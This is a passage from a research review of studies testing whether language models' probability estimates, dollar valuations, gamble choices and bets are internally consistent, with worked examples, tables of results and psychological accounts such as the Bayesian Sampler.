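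Wolf and colleagues found widespread inconsistencies across several subjects and a range of frontier models. They also describe a "macro fallacy", in which the average of a model's estimates for many subgroups is often closer to data from real people than its direct estimate for the whole group. A later section covers which of two conflicting answers to trust.

Some of the gap may depend on how the tester asks about a subgroup. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares asking a model to describe a population's opinions with asking it to answer a survey in the role of many different people. In the second method, a model playing a given person usually gave the same answer on every call. Real people who fit the same description give different answers, so combining the model's replies can misstate the spread of opinion even if the model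 can describe that spread correctly. The study found the direct description more accurate, which is the opposite of the macro fallacy.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, measured the size of the gaps in a similar test of two systems that sort text into categories, Jev and a small open model called Laya. One dataset has 150 kinds of customer request, grouped into ten domains of 15. For each request, Joy asked which domain it belonged to and, separately, which kind it was. The probability of a domain should equal the total probability of its 15 kinds. In ten more questions, Joy told the model to assume each domain in turn and choose among its kinds, which gave a second way to calculate the probability of each kind.

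Joy measured disagreement as the amount of probability that would have to move between categories to make two sets of answers match. If a model gives banking 70% and travel 30% when asked for the domain, but its answers about specific requests add up to 45% for banking and 55% for travel, the disagreement is 0.25. Across three datasets, Jev's average disagreement about the broad categories ranged from 0.22 to 0.35, and Laya's from 0.42 to 0.69. The disagreement about specific labels must be at least as large, because differences within a category can cancel out when its labels are added up.

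Some of this inconsistency doesn't reflect conflicting judgments. Laya's software makes its probabilities more extreme when there are 11 or more options and less extreme when there are five or fewer, so the reported probabilities would be inconsistent even if the underlying scores were perfectly consistent. Joy also points out that telling a model to assume a domain changes both the instructions and the choices, so the model may interpret the question differently.

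### Separate calls and a shared conversation

In all of these tests, the model can't see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared this setup with asking the same questions in a single conversation. They built 30 scenarios around questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Ten pair an event with its negation, and ten pair two wordings of the same event. The other ten use a series of thresholds whose probabilities must satisfy an inequality. For example, Russia can't be more likely to control at least 75% of the Donbas than at least 70%.

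In separate conversations, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. In a shared conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in one of the 30 scenarios. The third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, which is older and has no reasoning mode, also improved markedly.

The table gives some of the pairs from separate conversations. The last column gives a bettor's guaranteed profit, calculated with the formula from earlier in this report. A profit of $0.01 or more counts as a failure.

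| Event | Model | Event | Second question | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | Gemini | 50% | Negation: 55% | $0.003 |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | Gemini | 35% | Negation: 88% | $0.079 |
| The same | Gemma | 15% | Negation: 80% | $0.004 |
| The same | Qwen | 20% | Negation: 90% | $0.020 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people before 2027 | Gemini | 3% | Rewording: 10% | $0.022 |
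| The same | Gemma | 20% | Rewording: 10% | $0.020 |

Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation. Of the 11 example pairs they publish that test an equality, three would pass at a $0.01 threshold. With no tolerance, noise alone can also cause violations. A model that answered 50% half the time and 55% the other half would give different answers to half of all questions asked twice, even with identical wording.

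A few of the question pairs are faulty. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. If Musk resigned, the answer to both would be no, so the two probabilities needn't add up to 1. Another pair treats courts "blocking" restrictions on postal voting as equivalent to "striking down" those restrictions. Courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% are reasonable. But these faults can't explain the improvement in a shared conversation, because the questions were the same.

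Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but lack a set of beliefs that carries over from one conversation to the next. The claim that they can apply the rules is well supported, but a model that can see its first answer may adjust the second to fit.

If a conversation opened with the question about a blockade of Taiwan, Gemini might answer 35% and then give 65% for no blockade. If it opened with the negation, Gemini might answer 88% and then give 12% for a blockade. Each conversation would be consistent, but the estimated risk in the first would be almost three times that in the second. A user who saw only one of them couldn't tell that the estimate depended on which question came first.

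### Does more reasoning help?

Potash found no evidence that writing out more reasoning before answering makes models more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two most consistent models, averaged about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. DeepSeek came third and averaged 16,900. Gemini, GLM and Grok were less consistent and averaged between 4,400 and 7,200.

These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also looked at each model separately. Across different items, longer reasoning went with larger residuals for Haiku (correlation 0.25) and smaller ones for GPT (−0.22). But a hard item can both lengthen the reasoning and increase the residual, so Potash compared three wordings of the same question. The seven models' correlations between reasoning length and residual size were then between −0.08 and 0.13, and none could be distinguished from zero.

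This evidence can't rule out a modest effect. Gemini's confidence interval, for instance, runs from −0.15 to 0.27. The evidence also covers only lengths that the models chose themselves. It doesn't show what happens when the same model runs at a higher reasoning setting, because Potash kept each model at a single setting: low for Grok, high for GLM and DeepSeek, and medium for the rest.

Turning reasoning on seems to make models more consistent. Faghih and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning, and found that rewording changed the answers less often when the models reasoned, although it still changed many. Filbry and colleagues found a larger benefit in the game of 20 Questions, where a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes/no questions. After each reply, they asked the model how well each candidate animal fitted all the replies so far, and compared its answer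 with the result of combining its judgments about each individual reply using Bayes' rule. The two soon differed widely when the models didn't reason. All three models that had a reasoning option improved substantially when it was on, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Part of that improvement may come from a change in measurement. Filbry and colleagues used the probability of the next word for models that did not reason, and the number in the model's answer for models that did. The two methods can give quite different results, as they did for Qwen3.8-27B in the study by Li and colleagues.

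Additional reasoning may also stop helping quickly. In another task, where a model had to identify an invented protein from test results, Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B a calculation with an exact answer. The model gave the leading candidate a probability of 64% without reasoning and the correct 97% with it. But the models they inspected kept checking correct arithmetic for thousands of tokens. Such checking makes the reasoning longer without changing the answer, which would help explain why length predicted so little in Potash's data.

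### Comparing the results

Models seem to handle negation very well in Potash's results and poorly in those of Filbry and colleagues, even though both studies asked the questions in separate calls. The difference is probably due to the kind of question. When a question about a pump states every number, only one probability is correct, so a model that calculates it correctly each time will give consistent answers. A question about Taiwan doesn't contain enough information to determine the probability, so one call can reach 35% and another 12%, both by sensible reasoning.

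This would also explain why rewording affects GPT-4.1 less on mathematics than on obscure facts, and why Potash's models did worst on claims with several parts and no numbers. If the explanation is right, good results on calculations are weak evidence of how consistent a model will be on forecasts. But the studies also used different models. Potash tested models from 2026, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 are older, and none of these studies tested Potash's seven models on open-ended forecasts. Some of the difference may therefore come from newer models being more consistent.

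The failure rates can't be ranked against each other because the studies count failures differently. For example, Filbry and colleagues count answers of 50% for a Democrat winning in 2028 and 55% for a Democrat not winning as a violation. The same answers pass the consistency test used by Paleka and colleagues, and their gap of 0.05 is only a quarter of the gap that Fluri and colleagues called a strong violation. In Potash's units, their residual would be 0.20, close to Grok's average.

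The number of answers in each comparison matters too. Suppose each rewording of a question has a 5% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others. A test with one rewording would find disagreement on 5% of questions, and a test with ten would find it on about 40%, even though the model is equally consistent in both. To compare tasks fairly, a tester would need to give the same models every kind of question, use the same number of answers in each comparison, and measure the gaps between answers on one scale.

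## Do models value the same thing equally when asked in different ways?

Developers increasingly use language models to estimate a person's preferences, such as how much a particular traveller would pay for a shorter flight. The traveller describes what they want in a sentence or two, the model turns the description into dollar values, and a program uses those values to choose a flight. Nobody can look up the correct values, but values that come from one set of preferences must be consistent, so a tester can still check them against each other.

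*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from two kinds of question. The first asks for the most the person would pay for an item. The second presents two offers, each an item with a listed price, and asks how much the second offer's price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. If the answer is positive, the price would have to rise, so the person prefers the second offer at its listed price, and if it is negative, they prefer the first.

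### How the prices and the payment fit together

Write U(x) for what item x is worth to the person in dollars. An offer of x at price p is then worth U(x) − p, the value left after paying. The most the person would pay for x is U(x), because at that price nothing is left. Now compare x at price p with y at price q. If adding r to the second price makes the two offers equally good, then

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p,

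and therefore

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Suppose an eight-hour flight costs $300 and a five-hour flight costs $420. In separate calls, a model gives $400 as the most the traveller would pay for the slow flight and $550 for the fast one. The slow flight is then worth $100 more than its price and the fast one $130 more, so the fast flight could cost another $30 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the model gives −$20 when asked for this amount directly, the residual is −$50, or about 14% of the average listed price. A program would book the fast flight if it used the maximum prices, but the slow one if it used the direct comparison.

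### Can any set of values explain the answers?

In July 2026, Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions about 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms. They asked each question 15 times, in separate calls. Each question came with a short description of the user's priorities, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." The models had to name a maximum price in 60 of the questions and compare two offers in the other 240.

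The main test measures how closely a single set of values can account for a model's answers. For each subject and user description, a program assigns values to all the items so that the answers they imply are as close as possible to the model's average answers. The values are otherwise unrestricted, so each hour saved, for instance, need not be worth the same amount. To measure the remaining misfit, the program squares the gap between each average answer and the implied one, averages the squares and takes the square root. This is the root mean squared error.

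In the flight example, the program has to fit three answers ($400, $550 and −$20) by choosing two values. The best fit is $416.67 for the slow flight and $533.33 for the fast one. These values imply a payment of −$3.33, so each answer is off by $16.67, which is also the misfit.

Random variation would produce some misfit even in a consistent model, so Ford and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much. For each question, they take the spread of the model's 15 answers around their average and centre it on the answer that the best-fitting values imply. This gives them a simulated model with the same noise as the real one but perfectly consistent averages. They draw new answers from it, fit the values again and record the misfit, repeating the process 2,000 times. If the real misfit is larger than almost all of the simulated ones, noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

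Each model took nine of these tests, one for each of three user descriptions in each of three subjects. Five models failed all nine after a Bonferroni correction. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B failed only four, but not because its answers fit together better. On flights, it had the largest average misfit of the six models but failed only one of the three tests, because its answers varied so much between calls that noise could explain most of the misfit.

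The table's first three columns of figures show the average misfit as a percentage of listed prices. The last three show the results of two narrower tests, which compare individual answers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Payment differs from maximum prices | Preferred offer reverses | Payment differs from sum of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
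| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

The misfit was much larger for hotels, but the subjects aren't directly comparable. The program used about 20 values to fit 38 or 39 answers about flights or apartments, but only three to fit 23 answers about hotels. If the errors were unrelated to each other, this alone would make the hotel misfit about a third larger, but it was at least four times as large. The hotel rooms also differed far more from one another than the flights did, ranging from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night.

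### Where the answers conflict

One of the narrower tests, illustrated by the flight example, compares a model's stated payment with the payment implied by its two maximum prices. Ford and colleagues made 48 of these comparisons for each model and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each residual. Between 41.7% and 87.5% of the intervals excluded zero, depending on the model.

As with any significance test, even a small gap can cause a failure if it is measured precisely. Ford and colleagues therefore also counted the cases where the two methods favoured different offers and neither preference was likely to be due to noise. This happened in one to six of the 48 comparisons (2.1% to 12.5%).

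The largest gaps rarely changed which offer was preferred. Across all six models, about half of the 72 hotel comparisons had a gap of at least 25% of the average price, even at the low end of its confidence interval, but the preferred offer reversed in only one of the 72. Only six of the 108 flight comparisons had gaps that large, but the preferred offer reversed in 12. As with the decision about the tent, even a large gap is harmless if both answers lead to the same choice. The hotel gaps would still matter if the program used the dollar figures directly, for example to decide how much to bid for a room.

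The other test uses only comparisons between offers. The payment for moving from offer A to offer C should equal the payment for moving from A to B plus the payment for moving from B to C, because the value of B cancels out:

[U(C) − U(A)] = [U(B) − U(A)] + [U(C) − U(B)],

where U here means the value left after paying the listed price. These *path sums* usually came closer to the direct answers than the maximum prices did. The share of significant gaps still ranged from 6.2% for Qwen to 68.8% for Claude, but the preferred offer almost never reversed.

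The values a model gives to small changes may not add up to the value it gives the whole change. Suppose a model values 160 extra square feet in an apartment at $160 a month but values any 10 extra square feet at $15. Sixteen steps of 10 square feet then add up to $240, a gap of $80. Ford and colleagues divided four paths, each changing only floor area or travel time, into 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The average gap for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, grew from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with 16. It also grew for all the other models, though not always steadily.

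Some of this growth could be noise. A comparison with 16 steps combines 17 average answers, while one with two steps combines three. If every answer were equally noisy, the random error would be about 2.4 times as large with 16 steps. The gap for GPT-5.5 only doubled, so noise might account for all of its growth, but the gap for GPT-OSS more than quadrupled.

Ford and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question, so some of the disagreement may depend on that wording. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms with different features and prices, and used the choices to estimate how much extra each model would pay for a feature such as a view. The estimates varied widely when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

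### What if a dollar isn't always worth the same?

The identity depends on *quasi-linearity*, economists' term for the assumption that paying p dollars lowers the value of an offer by exactly p, whatever the item and however much the person is already spending. This is the only assumption Ford and colleagues make about how people value things. If it doesn't hold, a model can give sensible answers and still fail the test.

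Suppose a renter can't spend more than $2,500 a month. The most they could pay is $2,500 for a good apartment and $2,500 for a splendid one, which implies that the two are worth the same. But if both cost $1,500, the renter might pay $600 more for the splendid one. The residual is $600, even though a real person with this budget would give the same three answers.

One of Ford and colleagues' apartment descriptions mentions such a limit. The user wants more space "while still staying within a reasonable rental budget". For five of the six models, the apartment misfit was larger with this description than with the other two, as we would expect if a budget limit were the cause. But this description also emphasizes space the most, which could increase the misfit by itself, so the result is only weak evidence for the budget explanation. Budgets are also a less likely explanation for the flights,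 which cost a few hundred dollars and still produced most of the reversals.

The maximum-price question also doesn't specify what happens if the person refuses. In the identity, the maximum price is the one at which the person would be equally happy to buy nothing. But for a five-star room, a model might answer as if the traveller could go to another five-star hotel, and give a typical price for one. For a half-star room, it might answer as if the alternative were another half-star room. The two maximum prices would then be relative to different alternatives, so subtracting one from the other would not give the difference in value.

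In its simplest form, quasi-linearity also implies that the most a person would pay for something equals the least they would accept to give it up. People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) describes as one of the most robust findings in behavioural economics. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked several open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B, for both prices and found that their selling prices were lower than their buying prices. These models were therefore inconsistent by the standard of quasi-linearity, but they weren't imitating the usual human inconsistency.

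A failed test therefore shows that the model's answers don't come from one set of fixed dollar values. This matters to a developer whose program assumes such values, whatever the reason for the failure. The failure doesn't show that the model misunderstood the user, or which of its answers the user would agree with. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the questions, so their results can't show whether the models were less consistent than the people they were standing in for.

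### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Someone who prefers one of two gambles shouldn't demand a higher price for the other. An experiment in 2026 tested this on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each of its 28 main pairs set a likely small prize against an unlikely large one. An invented example is an 80% chance of $5 against a 20% chance of $20, both of which pay $4 on average. The model chose between the gambles in one call and gave a selling price for each in two separate calls. The experiment also included eight control pairs. It used three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten samples of every question, for a total of 25,920 calls.

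The models often chose the safer gamble and put a higher price on the riskier one. To measure how often, let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price, with a tie counting as half. A randomly drawn choice and price comparison conflict with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers cases where a model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher, and the second covers the reverse. In the main prompt format, the two terms totaled 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. All four models were more consistent at their highest setting, with Claude improving the most and GPT the least. Conflicts were rare in the control pairs, where one gamble was plainly better than the other.

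The 48.4% total is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that chose and priced at random would score 50%. But a random model would conflict equally often in both directions. The tested models chose the safer gamble and priced the other higher 38.9% of the time, and did the reverse 9.5% of the time. Subtracting the second term of the formula from the first leaves c − v, so the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest reasoning settings, the difference was about 20 points. Taking only ten samples of each question can't explain this gap, because sampling errors cancel out over many pairs. Noisy pricing could explain it. If a model's prices vary more at random than its choices do, the variation pulls v closer to 50% than c, however many samples the tester takes.

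Ties could also explain part of the difference. A model that priced both gambles at $4 and always chose the safer one would have a c of 1 and a v of 0.5. It would score 50%, with every conflict in the first direction. But always choosing the same one of two equally valuable gambles isn't contradictory. In the experiment, prices within 25 cents of each other counted as ties, and many of the pairs had similar average payouts.

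There is other evidence that models prefer safe options. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a gamble or a sure amount with the same average payout. When each choice came in a separate conversation, GPT-5.2 took the gamble 28% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 32% and Grok 4.3 38%. GPT-4o mini, an older model, took it 57% of the time.

### The same reversal in people

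Psychologists have known about this pattern for more than 50 years. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets and later to name a selling price for each bet. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payouts were nearly equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. Of the 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

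The table compares the rates in their three experiments with those for the models.

| Who answered | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 people, imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 people, imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 people, real bets, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% |
| Four models, lowest reasoning settings | 38.9% | 9.5% |
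| Four models, highest reasoning settings | 25.4% | 5.3% |

The models' rates are similar to people's, but the gambles were different, and the figures for people compare each person's own choices and prices. The human pattern also depends on the unit people use to state a value. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people tended to give riskier gambles higher values in money. When they instead stated the probability of winning that would make another gamble equally good, they gave the safer gambles higher values and the overall reversal disappeared. In the 2026 experiment, models priced gambles only in money.

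Economists still disagree about what the human results mean. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out that stable preferences can look inconsistent if people state prices less reliably than they choose. Suppose someone slightly prefers the safer gamble. They might choose it 80% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time, because their prices are noisier. Both figures are above 50%, so one preference can explain both. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of past experiments were compatible with stable preferences under such assumptions.

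That is weak evidence that preferences are stable, because the comparison misses many real inconsistencies. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to the prices that person set, and made stronger assumptions about the noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The inconsistencies no longer had a general direction, though. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when setting prices in the other half.

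This reasoning suggests a stricter test for models, which is to ask about the same two gambles hundreds of times and check whether c and v fall on the same side of 50%. That much repetition would be impractical with a person. If a model chooses the safer gamble 95% of the time and prices it higher 55% of the time, noisy pricing could fully explain the difference. If it prices the safer gamble higher only 20% of the time, its choices and prices point to opposite preferences.

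### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance should be willing to bet on it at odds that imply a 45% chance. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models' bets matched their stated probabilities on 366 questions from Metaculus. They asked each model for the probability of each event and, separately, had it bet some of an imaginary $100 at odds based on the site's forecast.

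In one version of the test, Pal and colleagues told the models to size their bets by the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets. If a bettor's probability s is higher than the market's probability m, the bettor should stake a fraction (s − m) / (1 − m) of their money on "yes". With s at 0.554 and m at 0.454, a bettor with $100 should stake $18.30. Pal and colleagues also scored the direction of each bet, which only requires comparing the two probabilities. No model bet in the direction of its stated probability more than 79% of the time under any method they tried, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

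The models could follow the instructions in a simpler case. When Pal and colleagues offered them a bet on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads, six of the seven always chose the right side. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also staked exactly the right amount.

A model might reasonably revise its estimate after seeing the market's probability, but that doesn't easily explain a bet in the wrong direction. A model that starts at 60% and sees a market at 45% might move to 50%, which would still favour "yes". It would have to move below 45% to favour "no". Noise could push some estimates that far, but it shouldn't by itself make a model bet against its stated probability most of the time. The prompt may have contributed, because the betting prompt that Pal and colleagues publish illustrates the Kelly rule only with a bet on "yes", whereas their coin-toss prompt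 has an example for each side.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found closer agreement in medical decisions. They gave models patient descriptions and asked for the probability of an illness. In separate calls, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models were Llama-4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning.

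Their test checks whether a model's stated probability sums up everything it has concluded about a patient's illness. If it does, the model's decision to diagnose can't add any information about whether the patient is ill. Take all the patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease. Those it diagnoses should have the disease as often as those it doesn't. If the diagnosed patients have it more often, the decision must reflect information that the 30% left out. The test makes no assumption about how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm but, unlike the other tests in this section, it requires knowing which patients were actually ill.

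All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To see how much information the probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and then from both the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. They conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true on average but not for every task, since the reduction for DeepSeek on heart disease was 22%.

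Noise and rounding could also cause failures. A model might estimate 27% for one patient and 33% for another, report 30% for both and diagnose only the second. The decision would then add information beyond the reported 30%, even though the model had acted on its own estimates.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Only Llama, on the fever task, clearly failed this check. These results look much better than the betting results, but the standard was looser, because a model could pass with almost any attitude to risk and error, as long as it applied that attitude consistently. Pal and colleagues specified the goal and the odds, which left only one correct direction for each bet. They also tested mostly older models.

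Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities on the same medical tasks followed the law of total probability. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model can act in line with the probability it states for each patient even if its probabilities for different groups of patients are inconsistent with each other.

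## What patterns do the failures follow, and what could explain them?

A tester can learn something about the cause of an inconsistency by looking at which identities fail and in which direction. For example, a model that moves every answer toward 50% misses some identities by a predictable amount and satisfies others exactly. A model that misreads one question has a large residual on that item and none elsewhere.

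### Answers too close to 50%

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "icy" and "snowy", and half concerned politics and society. For each pair they asked for the probabilities of A, B, both, at least one, A without B, and B without A. They combined the answers into eight expressions that should all equal zero, including these two:

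- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The first expression has two plus terms and two minus terms, while the second has one more plus term than minus terms. In people, expressions of the first kind average about zero. Those with one extra plus term average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as far above zero. All four models showed the same relationship. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

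Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the *Bayesian Sampler*, a model of human judgment from Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020). In this model, a person judges a probability by recalling or imagining N cases and counting those in which the event happens. Because a small sample can mislead, the person then adds b imaginary cases in which the event happens and b in which it doesn't. With b = 1, someone who remembers a single throw at a coconut, which hit, would estimate the probability of a hit as 2/3 instead of 1.

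If the event's underlying probability is p, the count averages Np, so the average estimate is

(Np + b) / (N + 2b).

This moves every probability toward 0.5. The table shows the effect on the 100 futures from earlier in this report, with N = 10 and b = 1.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.583 |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.667 |
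| A and not B | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| B and not A | 0.20 | 0.250 |

The first expression is still zero, since 0.500 + 0.583 − 0.417 − 0.667 = 0 (before rounding), but the second is 0.500 + 0.250 − 0.667 = 0.083. Each estimate is the sum of Np / (N + 2b) and b / (N + 2b). The first parts cancel because the underlying probabilities satisfy the identity. The second part, which is 1/12 here, is added for every plus term and subtracted for every minus term. The result is therefore 0.083 if there is one more plus term than minus terms, and 0.167 if there are two more. For example, the three separate ways for A or B to happen have estimates of 0.167, 0.250 and 0.417. These add up to 0.833, which is 0.167 more than the estimate for "A or B".

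Negation tests can't detect this pull, because it raises the estimate for an unlikely event by exactly as much as it lowers the estimate for the opposite, so the two still add up to 1. The error appears with longer lists of outcomes. If exactly one of five outcomes must happen and a forecaster of this kind judges each separately, its estimates add up to 1.25. The near-perfect totals that Potash found for current models don't rule out a pull toward 0.5, because most of the lists in that study had only two entries.

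However, the surplus-term pattern shows only that the answers share an upward offset, not that the model samples anything. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would also produce the pattern, with misses of 0.5 and 1, and so would a model that computed each probability correctly and then added 0.05. Negation pairs can help distinguish these explanations, because the model that adds 0.05 would give an event and its negation a total of 1.10 instead of 1.

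Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times with random sampling on, and found that answers to the same question varied most when their average was near 0.5. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this, but so do many other accounts, because answers that average 0.02 can't vary much when none can be below zero.

### Imagined cases or misread ones?

A rival account, *probability theory plus noise*, explains the pull without any deliberate caution. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, people count remembered cases and report the fraction in which the event happened, but they misread each case with probability d. A "yes" becomes a "no" or the reverse. The average estimate is then

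(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

If the misreading rate d equals b / (N + 2b), this estimate is the same as the Bayesian Sampler's for every p. With N = 10 and b = 1, d is 1/12, which gives every number in the table above. No test can separate the two accounts using only average answers about single events, or about whether "both" or "either" of two events will happen.

Conditional probabilities can distinguish the two accounts. In the noise account, someone judging how likely ice is on a frosty day first picks out the frosty days, then counts the icy ones among them, and can make mistakes at both steps. In the Bayesian Sampler, the person judges a conditional probability in the same way as any other probability. Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the true conditional probability is 80%. With the same settings as before, the Bayesian Sampler predicts an average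 answer of 75%. The noise account predicts 46%, because nearly half of the days the person counts as frosty weren't frosty.

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people questions of this kind, using "icy" and "frosty" as a rare pair and "normal" and "typical" as a common one. They combined the answers into eight averages that should be zero under the noise account. Seven differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts. In a second experiment, with less closely related weather conditions, these averages couldn't distinguish between the accounts.

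The accounts also differ over extreme answers. With N = 10 and b = 1, the Bayesian Sampler can't produce an estimate below 1/12 or above 11/12, while a noisy count can come out at 0 or 10 out of 10. The human evidence was mixed. The Bayesian Sampler fitted the spread of people's answers better than the noisy count if they imagined few cases, but not if they imagined many.

Zhu and Griffiths asked the language models no conditional questions, and they acknowledge that their results don't distinguish between the accounts. They favour the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word can be written as Bayesian inference about the process that produced the text. That derivation assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may not hold for individual tokens. Their argument is an analogy, and the icy and frosty questions would test the Bayesian Sampler more directly.

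### When "both" gets a higher probability than one part

A uniform pull toward 0.5 keeps probabilities in the right order, so on average it can't make "A and B" look likelier than A. People often judge "A and B" likelier anyway, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. Zhu and colleagues explain it by assuming that people imagine fewer cases for compound events because each case takes more effort to check. Suppose A has a probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has 0.08. With ten cases, the average estimate for A is 0.167. With only four cases, the average for "A and B" is (0.32 + 1) / 6 = 0.22.

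Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, for the fallacy. They gave it the age, sex, education and home state of 553 Americans who had judged Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances in several states before the 2020 election, then asked it the same 78 questions each person had answered. GPT-5 rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people. Its probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to almost exactly 1, while people's totals were off by 0.25 on average.

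GPT-5's context always included its last seven answers, so this wasn't a test of separate calls. The six questions about single states came first, so the model could calculate Trump's chance in Ohio by subtracting Biden's from 100. Many of the questions about two states came after those answers had left the context. Answers agreed when they were given close together but often disagreed when they were further apart, as we would expect if the model had no other record of its earlier answers.

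GPT-5 also gave "A or B" a lower probability than it gave one of the two alone in 18.7% of cases, and the simulated people who made more of one error also made more of the other (a correlation of 0.97). The two errors were unrelated in real people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism causes both errors in GPT-5, and compare it with a theory of judgment based on the mathematics of quantum probability.

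A simpler explanation for the correlation may be that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, while those of the people in the study did not. Suppose a model with this property gives Trump a 25% chance of winning Ohio but a 30% chance of winning both Ohio and Michigan. It then gives Biden a 75% chance of winning Ohio but only a 70% chance of winning at least one of the two states. The error about "both" produces an equally large error about "either". The questions covered every combination of candidates, so each "both" had an "either" as its opposite. A model whose probabilities always add up to 1 in this way, for compound events as well as single ones, must therefore make the two errors equally often.

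### Errors that belong to one item

If one shared habit caused most inconsistencies, models would tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Potash's results for seven models from 2026 don't look like that. For six of them, the average lean accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent inconsistency, and variation from item to item accounted for the rest. (GLM 5.3 was the exception at about 40%, but it had little persistent inconsistency to explain.)

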